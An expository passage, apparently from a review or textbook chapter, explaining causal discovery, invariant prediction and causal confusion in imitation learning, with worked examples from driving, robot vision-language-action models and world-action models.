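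Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990) gave a graphical test for the general case. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *unshielded colliders*. An unshielded collider is a variable, like Ben in the fourth arrangement, with arrows from two variables that have no arrow between them. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. Only four classes contain a single graph: the one with no arrows, and the three with an unshielded collider. Six graphs have arrows between all three pairs, and observation can't distinguish between them.

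Even finding the right class requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that effects never cancel out exactly. Only under this assumption is an independence evidence of a missing arrow. A good thermostat violates it. Cold weather cools the room and the heating compensates, so the recorded room temperature is the same in all weather. A learner that assumed faithfulness would conclude that the weather doesn't affect the room. Regulators are meant to cancel out such effects, so the assumption is risky wherever a competent agent is already at work. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that faithfulness is also untestable.

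### Learning the effect of one action

An agent doesn't always need the whole graph. A doctor choosing between treatments only needs P(Y | do(A = a)), the probability of each outcome Y after each treatment a. The doctor can calculate this from records of past treatments if three conditions hold, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls consistency, exchangeability and positivity.

Consistency means that if someone happened to receive treatment a, their outcome is the one they would have had if they had been given a. It fails when one name covers several treatments. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) cites the "effect of obesity" on heart disease as a classic example. Surgery, dieting and illness can all end someone's obesity, but they may affect the heart differently.

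Exchangeability, also called no unmeasured confounding, requires that who gets the treatment be as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics L. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training program. Motivated people are more likely to enroll and more likely to find work even without the program, so L has to include motivation.

Positivity means that every treatment has a probability above zero for every value of L. The University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* adds that reliable estimates often require the probability to stay above some fixed minimum.

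Let Y(a) be the outcome a person would have under treatment a. Then

P(Y(a) = y | l) = P(Y(a) = y | A = a, l) = P(Y = y | A = a, l)

The first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency. Positivity ensures that the last expression has some cases behind it. Averaging over L gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, l) P(l), summed over the values l

If the treatment is random for everyone, L drops out and P(y | do(a)) is simply P(y | a).

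The formula gives the right answer for the hypothetical drug from the first section, which looked effective in the records but would save only 25 percent of patients if everyone took it. About 24 percent of patients have high blood pressure. Among those who took the drug, all patients with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.6 percent of the others did. Weighting these survival rates by each group's share of all patients gives 0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 1.6, or about 25 percent.

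The calculation works only because the physicians broke their own rule one time in ten. If they had never given the drug to a patient with normal blood pressure, nobody could have known the 1.6 percent figure. If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, the remaining data would not have shown that it was missing. In one of Ni's examples, a hidden common cause of X and Y leaves the independence pattern of a chain X → Y → W intact, but it inflates the apparent effect of X on Y from 1 to 1.5 when all coefficients and variances are set to 1.

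### Assumptions that break the tie

With stronger assumptions about how causes produce their effects, a learner can tell which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin flip, scored +1 or −1, and Y is X plus the result of a second flip scored the same way, so Y is −2, 0 or 2. The learner assumes that the effect is a multiple of the cause plus noise independent of the cause, and tries both X as the cause of Y and Y as the cause of X.

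Predicting Y from X leaves an error of +1 or −1, equally often for each value of X, as the assumption requires. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, so the error can't be independent noise, and the learner concludes that X causes Y. Testing for correlation would not have been enough, because in both directions the error is uncorrelated with the variable used to make the prediction.

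LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), a method from 2006, uses this principle. It works for any number of variables as long as the noise is not Gaussian, meaning it doesn't follow a bell curve. With Gaussian noise, a linear fit in either direction leaves an error independent of the predictor, so the data don't determine which variable is the cause.

The data determine the causal direction here only because of the assumption. Someone could reproduce the data exactly by drawing Y first, then setting X to the sign of Y, or tossing a coin for X if Y is 0. Y would then cause X. Ni makes the same point about any two categorical variables, either of which can be the cause if there are no limits on the functions and the noise. Some of the usual restrictions also stop helping when variables have only two values, like the neighbors' answers.

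Other assumptions can identify the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. If every variable in a linear chain has noise of the same variance, the first variable has the smallest total variance, because each later variable also varies with the one before it. In a chain of three variables where each effect has a coefficient of 1, the variances are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. But changing the last variable's units from meters to kilometers would divide its variance by a million and make it look like the first. Curved relationships can also reveal the direction, because noise that is scattered evenly when the effect is predicted from the cause is usually scattered unevenly when the cause is predicted from the effect.

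### How many experiments are enough?

Experiments make many of these assumptions unnecessary. Setting a variable at random is an intervention, so any variable still associated with it must be one of its effects. However, the experiment does not reveal what normally influences the randomized variable.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments are needed to determine the causal graph of N variables. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and sometimes all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

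The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. An experiment that randomizes one variable of a pair shows whether that variable affects the other. One that randomizes neither shows whether an arrow connects them, but may not show its direction. An experiment that randomizes both reveals nothing about the pair. Each pair needs either one test of each informative kind or a test in each direction. For eight variables, numbered 0 to 7, the following plan is enough:

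| Experiment | Variables set at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None |

Each of the first three experiments randomizes the variables whose numbers have a 1 in a particular binary place. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes one but not the other. But variable 7 (111 in binary) is randomized in all three, so they can't show what affects it. The fourth experiment, passive observation, provides this information. Without variable 7, the first three would be enough.

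Limits on what the experimenter can do increase the number of experiments needed. If each experiment can randomize at most two of the eight variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives five experiments. Prior knowledge about the graph can reduce that number.

The counts hold only if there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias, and if the independences in the data match the graph exactly. Each experiment must also reveal these independences without error, so the counts don't include the repetitions that real measurements need. For systems with hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) larger ones, are enough. An agent must also be able to randomize the relevant variables, and a delivery rover, for example, can vary its speed and route but not the weather.

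### Causes hidden in raw observations

So far, the learner has been given the variables. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it has to find the variables before it can look for causal links between them. Kori and Russo use the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Its causal graph should relate the blocks and their positions, since a graph of pixels would be little use.

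Observation alone can't determine these variables either. Suppose each image shows one block, whose horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂ vary independently along bell curves with the same spread. A learner could instead describe the block with

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

which are its positions along the two diagonals. These are also independent, with exactly the same distributions, and determine the image just as well. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any set of independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternatives that mix all of them together and fit the data equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models that were supposed to separate such factors. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

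Mixed variables can make a simple intervention look complicated to an agent. A sideways push changes only one of the unmixed variables, z₁, but it changes both mixed variables, u and v. Holding the block at one horizontal position is a simple intervention on z₁, but a robot that used u and v would see them suddenly start to vary together.

The same intervention can reveal the right variables. While z₁ is fixed and z₂ varies, a learned variable a·z₁ + b·z₂ stays constant only if b is zero. Any learned variable that stops moving must therefore be z₁, the horizontal position, up to its scale and starting point. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to prove that hidden variables can be identified by interventions that fix them, if the observations are a polynomial function of those variables.

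In the same year, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped the restriction to polynomials and did not assume that the learner knows which variable each intervention affects. With two hidden variables, ordinary data and one intervention on each are enough to determine cause and effect, apart from finely tuned exceptions. With more than two, their proof uses two different interventions on each hidden variable, or twenty altered environments for ten variables. Each intervention must completely cut the variable off from its causes, as do(X = x) does.

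More recent results handle more complex hidden structures but assume linear equations. Ni's review describes a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues that separates feedback loops from hidden common causes when the hidden factors are Gaussian and the other noise is not. A 2026 result by Dai and colleagues allows any arrangement of hidden variables and loops, as long as the noise is non-Gaussian. It identifies the set of models that fit the data, which may contain many models.

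Kori and Russo argue that full identification is usually the wrong goal, and propose asking instead which differences in each part of a world model are harmless for the task. For example, two robots might store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and decisions. Swapping slots is harmless if the robot swaps them everywhere, and so is measuring position in different units, but mixing the position of one block with the color of another generally isn't.

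### What stays the same across environments

Trainers often have data from several environments without knowing exactly what changed between them. Comparing the environments can still reveal which variable causes the other, even when data from any one of them can't. Suppose Y is b times X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, X also has variance 1, and b is 1 in one environment and 2 in another. Predicting Y from X leaves an error with variance 1 in both environments, while predicting X from Y leaves an error with variance 1/2 in the first and 1/5 in the second. If we assume that the strength of the effect can change between environments but the variance of the noise can't, only X causing Y fits the data.

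Invariant causal prediction, a method that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for the causes of a single target variable. It tests every set of possible predictors and keeps those whose relationship with the target is the same in every environment. It reports only the variables that all these sets share. If nothing has interfered with how the target responds to its causes, the probability that the method reports a variable that isn't a direct cause is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

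This caution can make the method's answer unhelpful. Suppose the fruit-sorting machine trains in two orchards. Crate color matches ripeness 99 percent of the time in one and 95 percent in the other. The color sensor is right 90 percent of the time in both, and half the fruit in each is ripe. The method rejects crate color because its relationship with ripeness changes. It keeps the sensor, but also the empty set, since the overall share of ripe fruit doesn't change either. The two sets have nothing in common, so the method reports no causes. This is correct, since the sensor doesn't make fruit ripe, but it doesn't help the machine sort.

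*Invariant risk minimization*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims at robust prediction instead. The learner chooses a representation Φ of its input and a classifier w that makes predictions from that representation. It solves

minimize Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments e,

subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If the machine has to state a probability of ripeness, no single rule for crate color is best in both orchards, because a red crate means 99 percent in one and 95 percent in the other. A reading of "ripe" from the sensor means 90 percent in both. The machine must therefore rely on the sensor, although crate color would have given it a better score in training.

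Two orchards are enough here because there is just one spurious correlate. In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that in a linear model, the number of training environments must exceed the number of spurious features. Each environment after the first removes one dimension from the space of spurious combinations that satisfy the constraint. With 50 spurious features, 20 environments leave 31 dimensions and 51 leave none. If any remain, some predictor that uses them satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the robust one, so the method ranks it higher. They also showed that with nonlinear models, the method can fail badly in any environment that isn't similar enough to the training environments.

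By contrast, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives only six experiments for a graph of 50 variables. The two numbers apply to different problems, since those experiments require the variables to be recorded and to have no hidden common causes. But they suggest how much a learner loses when it can't choose how its environments change and doesn't know what changed.

### The causal problem inside transfer learning

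*Transfer learning* means training in some environments to perform well in others. Richens and Everitt point out that it can contain a hidden problem of causal discovery. They consider a classifier that predicts a label Y from features X. If the classifier has low regret after every shift in the features and labels, their theorem implies that its policies encode the causal relationship between X and Y. A training method computes those policies from the training data, so it can reliably produce such a classifier only if the data and the method's assumptions together determine that relationship.

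Suppose a classifier has to diagnose a disease from whether patients sleep badly. In its training data, half the patients have the disease, half sleep badly, and the two go together 80 percent of the time. Assume that one causes the other and that they have no common cause. The classifier then moves to a new clinic, where 74 percent of patients sleep badly. There are two possible explanations:

| | The disease causes bad sleep | Bad sleep causes the disease |
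|---|---|---|
| What changed | 90% of patients now have the disease | 74% of patients now sleep badly |
| Disease among bad sleepers | 97% | 80% |
| Disease among good sleepers | 69% | 20% |

The classifier should diagnose the disease in patients who sleep well if the first explanation is true, but not if the second is. Both explanations fit its training data equally well, so it must follow the same policy in either case. Never diagnosing good sleepers has a regret of 0.10 under the first explanation, and always diagnosing them has a regret of 0.16 under the second. The best compromise is to diagnose 39 percent of them at random, which has a regret of 0.06 under both. No training method, network design or amount of data from the original clinic can guarantee a lower regret.

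The unlabeled data from the new clinic show how patients sleep but not who is ill. On their own, they didn't determine whether the disease causes bad sleep, but they can if the learner also knows what kind of shift took place. Suppose the staff report an outbreak that changed only how many people have the disease. If the disease didn't affect sleep, the share of bad sleepers would have stayed at 50 percent. Since it rose to 74 percent, the disease must cause bad sleep. Richens and Everitt describe this as possible "in principle", since it requires enough data to detect the change.

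Richens and Everitt conclude that impossibility results about causal discovery carry over to transfer learning. A learner can still succeed without a guarantee, because every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias may favor the true model. For example, a classifier that always assumed diseases cause symptoms would do well in many clinics. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that neural networks have a wide range of such biases, which may be enough for many practical tasks.

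Kugler and colleagues give examples of methods that succeed without a guarantee. One algorithm, VarSortRegress, assumes that variables with more variance come later in the causal order. This tends to be true in common benchmarks, so the algorithm can do well on them, but changing the variables' units could make it fail. Another algorithm, FLOP, was designed for Gaussian noise and can only identify an equivalence class of graphs. On random graphs with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise, it still recovered the structure better than a version of LiNGAM whose assumptions all held. These graphs had small equivalence classes, so FLOP had to guess the direction of only a few arrows. On chains of 50 variables, where 50 graphs are equivalent, it guessed the directions at random and did worse than LiNGAM.

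A more deliberate bias is to prefer whichever model adapts fastest when the environment changes. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2020, reasoning that an intervention changes only one part of the true model but may change every part of a wrong one. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on pairs of variables with 20 values each. After an intervention on the cause, the model with the correct direction has 20 parameters to adjust and the reversed model has 420, and the correct model did adapt faster. After interventions on the effect, the reversed model was often faster, and for one common way of generating the data it was faster on average. With that kind of data, a learner guided by adaptation speed would tend to find the right direction from an equal mix of both interventions, but the wrong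 one from interventions on the effect alone.

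## Why do imitators learn correlates of the expert's actions instead of their causes?

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. In its simplest form, *behavioral cloning*, a neural network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed, and the agent then takes the actions the network predicts. The recordings are observational data, so they may not determine which observations caused the expert's actions. Causal confusion occurs when the imitator relies on correlates or effects of those actions instead of their causes.

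### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with an imagined car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images of the windshield and the dashboard, and an identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well in training, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light.

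Training can favor the light because the light may predict the expert's braking better than the network's own detection of pedestrians does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in every 200 video frames the expert brakes for the 20 consecutive frames in which a pedestrian is in the road, and that the light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A policy that brakes when the light is on disagrees with the expert in only two of the 200 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. If the network misjudges at random, in 2 percent of frames, whether a pedestrian is there, a policy that brakes for pedestrians disagrees with the expert in four frames and so has a higher training error.

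Using both clues doesn't solve the problem. When the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, a false alarm is more likely than the start of a real stop, and the expert brakes only about 21 percent of the time. The best prediction whenever the light is off is therefore that the expert won't brake. A car that acts on this prediction starts with the light off, so it never brakes, and the light never comes on.

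The past is a confounder because it affects both the light and the expert's current action. If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago, the expert braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the expert brakes now too. Held-out recordings, which the network didn't see in training, contain the same correlation because the expert controls the light in them too. The correlation breaks only when the imitator drives, because its own earlier actions then control the light. An imitator can therefore cause a distribution shift just by acting, whereas the fruit-sorting machine failed when other people changed the crates.

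### Copying past actions

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in five standard control tasks. The tasks were MountainCar (a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The researchers also trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

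The networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. Their errors on held-out demonstrations did not reveal the problem. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

The same pattern appears in a 2019 driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite. Dequan Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game from an overhead view. One network also received the car's past positions.

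| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The past positions improved prediction but made the driving worse on every measure. Past positions reveal past actions, and a driver usually keeps doing what they were doing a moment ago.

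Robot developers still face this problem. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often hurts performance. *Workspace Models* (2026) calls the tendency to repeat past actions "copycat behavior". But an agent without memory can't act on anything it no longer sees, like the blown fuse in the dark room. *BPP* therefore uses a separate vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, and drops the rest of the history.

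### Finding the expert's reasons

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that first trains a policy for every possible set of causes. Each of n observed variables either affects the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs. In the brake example, the four graphs have the expert's action depend on the pedestrian, the light, both or neither. One network can represent all the policies if, during training, it receives a randomly chosen list of the variables it may use, with all others set to zero.

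The learner then intervenes. If the expert is available, the learner acts for a while, then asks what the expert would have done in the situations where the candidates disagree most. For example, the expert wouldn't brake on a clear road with the light on, which is evidence that the light doesn't cause the braking. If the expert isn't available, the learner tries candidates and compares their total rewards. It doesn't have to try them all, because it can estimate how much each variable helps from the results of the candidates that used it.

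In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct variables. After tens of runs, the policies did almost as well as ones trained without the previous action. Expert queries also helped, though less. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, trial runs improved all three scores, but expert queries didn't work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. Trial runs are more effective because they measure reward directly, but demonstrations alone don't provide that information.

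The remedy works best when no variable mixes causes of the expert's actions with non-causes. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the remedy used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. For the games, they had to train another network to turn each image into 30 or 50 separate variables.

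They also prove that predicting the expert's response to every intervention requires the correct graph. Suppose someone sets all the observed variables by hand, so that the past no longer affects them. The past then can't make the light correlate with braking, so a variable is associated with the expert's action only if it affects that action. If the learner's predictions are right for every setting, its graph must have the same arrows into the action as the true graph. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every real effect shows up as an association.

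This graph contains only the expert's reasons for acting. An imitator could know that the expert brakes for pedestrians without knowing what braking does, so the proof requires the imitator to know much less than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires robust agents to know.

In MountainCar, passive causal discovery failed to identify the causes of the expert's actions. The car's position carried 0.377 bits of information about the expert's action, and its velocity carried 0.707 bits. But the previous state and action determine the current position and velocity. Given the previous state and action, position and velocity each added less than 0.02 bits, so a standard algorithm would rule out both as causes of the expert's action.

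### When the expert knows more than the imitator

The imitator in the brake example could see the pedestrian, but experts sometimes act on information that the recordings don't contain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is the right choice half the time, and that opening a box always reveals the prize.

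Both predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. In the notation of the first section, the model uses P(prize | a), which is 1, instead of P(prize | do(a)), which is 1/2.

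The mistake affects later choices if the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues consider a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best lever, θ, can update its beliefs about it after an action a and an outcome o in two ways:

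P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first formula treats the action as evidence, and the second treats it as an intervention. Suppose the imitator starts by pulling lever 3 and wins nothing. Under the first formula, the probability that lever 3 is best rises from 20 to 33 percent, because the pull makes it six times more likely relative to any other lever and the failure makes it only three times less likely. Under the second, only the failure counts, and the probability falls to 8 percent. An imitator using the first formula becomes more confident in lever 3 with every further pull, even if the lever never pays out.

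Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each formula. With the first formula, one imitator found the best lever, another pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, and the third pulled a different wrong lever 14 times. With the second formula, all three tried several levers and mostly pulled the best one by the end.

More recordings wouldn't correct the first formula, because that formula is the right one for predicting what the expert will do next. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the imitator acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The imitator learns to predict the expert's choice but experiences the consequences of its own. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to correct errors in unfamiliar situations, so it matters less as the imitator's predictions improve. When the expert has hidden information, the imitator needs this feedback even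 if it predicts the recorded actions perfectly.

Recordings alone can't replace this feedback. If the imitator pulls lever 3 where the recorded expert pulled lever 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with lever 3 may come from a machine with a different best lever. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a collection containing every possible sequence of actions and outcomes can't replace the feedback.

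*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that an imitator can identify the expert's policy despite hidden noise that affects both states and actions, if the noise is added to the action and its influence fades over time. Hidden information also does little harm if the observations reveal it. For example, an imitator that could read the best lever's number on the machine would not need to infer it from its own pulls.

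Language models can make the same mistake, since they learn from text by people who know things that the text doesn't state. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. A paper summary published by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes a related problem in which the hidden variable is the policy behind the actions. For example, a chess model trained on games by players of all levels might avoid a good sacrifice because many players who tried it blundered afterward.

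### Robots that ignore their instructions

Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks. In these recordings, each task often appears with a particular camera view or background. The model can then predict the right movement from the view or background without using the instruction. This is a form of *shortcut learning*.

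Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. The policies had learned both tasks from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings, but from different datasets within it.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. On 24 simulated tasks, a model that *LangForce* (2026) trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for a model trained with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images almost determined what to do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) therefore keeps the scenes of a popular benchmark but asks for a different task that is also possible in them. Leading models often performed the familiar task instead.

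### Which data help?

Xing and colleagues attribute these failures to the way robot data come together. Each dataset covers a few tasks from a few views, and different datasets hardly overlap. Suppose two datasets of equal size have no tasks or views in common, and tasks and views are independent within each. Xing and colleagues prove that the normalized mutual information between task and view, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, is then

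4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and the views in both datasets, in bits. With one task and one view per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But the view still reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, and so rules out half the tasks. Only overlap between the datasets can remove this clue.

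Xing and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on a real robot arm. They trained π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the views, the model succeeded in 20 percent of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means always doing the task filmed from that view in training. After they added recordings of a third task from both views, success on the swapped tasks rose to 75 percent and the shortcut score fell to zero.

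The third task made the view a poor predictor of the task. If all four combinations were equally common, a policy that ignored the instruction could choose the right task only half the time. But the new recordings didn't show either of the original tasks from the other view. A policy that did the first task whenever it saw the left view, unless the instruction named the third task, would have fitted the recordings as well as one that always followed the instruction. The data alone therefore didn't favor following the instruction over that policy, and the network's inductive bias was also needed.

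More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of views from two to ten but gave each task its own view. The success rate of a smaller model, MiniVLA, fell to zero on unfamiliar combinations of task and view, because each view now identified a single task.

If one view always goes with one task, more recordings of the same kind can't show which of the two matters, just as more tosses couldn't show which of the two coins depended on the other. In the brake example, two frames out of 200 have either the light on or a pedestrian present, but not both. If the network recognized pedestrians perfectly, it could learn from enough of those frames that braking for pedestrians is always right. But if it misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 2 percent of frames, its best prediction when the light is off is still not to brake, no matter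 how many frames it sees.

Giving some training frames more weight can help when collecting more data doesn't. If the frames in which the expert starts or stops braking counted five times in training, the best policy would be to brake whenever the network detects a pedestrian. The network would then disagree with the expert 2 percent of the time on ordinary recordings, up from 0.7 percent, but it would stop for pedestrians. *BPP* cites earlier work that gives extra weight to moments when the expert's action changes.

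Developers can also create the missing combinations artificially. Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each of the two original tasks from the other side, which raised success on the swapped tasks from 20 to 55 percent. This helped less than filming a third task but required no new recordings. In another experiment, they edited the images to swap objects between scenes, and the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, warn that too much synthetic data can make training unstable. They choose the mixture of real and generated videos by measuring how it changes the features a pretrained network extracts.

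Another option is to ask people for their reasons. If a bowl always stands beside the cup that a person picks up, a robot can't tell whether to reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) has people attach markers to the objects that matter and describe what they are doing. The markers provide information about causes that the actions alone don't contain. In the user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less total time to teach the robot.

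### Changing the training instead

Which correlates an imitator uses depends on the model as well as the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera view, and then swapped the views. Some models nearly always did the task that matched the view. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never did that task, but it rarely completed the right one either.

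Gerigk and colleagues then tried *task scrubbing*. They trained an additional classifier to identify the task from the network's visual features, and trained the network to change those features so that the classifier fails. This makes the images a less stable clue to the task, so the network relies more on the instruction. The table shows results without and with scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

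| Model | Did the task matching the view | Success with swapped views | Success with original views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing helped every model, but in one of its three runs, π0.5, the newer version of π0, still followed the view about 90 percent of the time. On a real robot, scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success from 0 to 100 percent when the cup's color and the background contradicted the instruction. After scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the network had kept the misleading information but stopped acting on it. Gerigk and colleagues tested the method only on pairs of tasks, and it requires a task label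 for each recording.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to predict features of the scene a few moments ahead. These features come from a separate network, first trained to recognize the same recording after changes in view, lighting or background, so that they describe the task and not the appearance.

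In a simulated test with swapped views, a standard policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. A policy that predicted ordinary visual features, which mix task and appearance, also never succeeded and scored 0.65. With the new features, the success rate was 58 percent and the shortcut score was 0.05. Learning to predict the future therefore didn't prevent causal confusion by itself, because the camera view helps predict what the future will look like. When the view and the instruction conflicted on a real robot, a version that used the new features only for the present did about as well as the full method (83 versus 80 percent).

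Kim and colleagues also trained a standard policy on the same altered recordings. In a broader test with changes in camera, lighting, background and image noise, that policy succeeded 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for the full method. But the full method relies on its designers to decide which changes are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern may be a distraction in one task and matter in another.

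Even the instruction can act as a spurious correlate. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models learned from scenes where the red object was always at the bottom. The word "red" triggered a downward movement even when the red object was at the top. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* when they moved objects in a simulation. Five of six models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts.

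Yet π0.5 could locate the moved object, as its attention shifted to the object's new position in the image when it processed the object's name. Zhang and colleagues identified two routes by which the instruction could influence the movement. In one, the part of the network that processes the image uses the instruction to find the object. In the other, the instruction affects the movement directly. By a stricter count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

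π0.5 still reached the right object 199 times out of 200 without the direct route when the objects were in their original places. Both routes had pointed to the same place throughout the recordings, so training on them never penalized the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the robot was acting, without retraining. In a larger test, the share of attempts that reached the moved object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent.

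## Can an agent learn cause and effect by watching alone?

The robots in the last section learned which movement goes with what they see. A newer kind of controller, the *world-action model*, first predicts what will happen next, for example as a short video, and then infers which action goes with that future. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that under ideal conditions this controller learns the same policy as a direct imitator trained on the same recordings, even though predicting the future might seem to teach it more about cause and effect. Yet other researchers have trained agents only on recordings, and these agents later discovered causal relations that the recordings never contained. The results are compatible because these agents' recordings included experiments, and the agents could also run their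 own.

### Predicting a future and comparing futures

Suppose a demonstrator pushes a cup across a table, gently 60 percent of the time and hard the other 40 percent. The cup falls over after 10 percent of gentle pushes and 50 percent of hard ones, so it stays upright in 74 percent of the recordings. A world-action model trained on these recordings predicts an upright cup 74 percent of the time, and infers a gentle push in 73 percent of those cases. It predicts a fallen cup the other 26 percent of the time, and infers a gentle push in 23 percent of those cases. Overall, it pushes gently 60 percent of the time, just as the demonstrator did.

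Yu proves that this always happens. If h is what the controller has observed so far, a is the action and y is the future, then

Σ P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h), summed over the futures y

The left side is the world-action model's policy, and the right side is the policy that behavioral cloning learns. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and a model that samples futures according to their predicted probabilities. With limited data, predicting futures may still help, for example by letting the model learn from large video collections.

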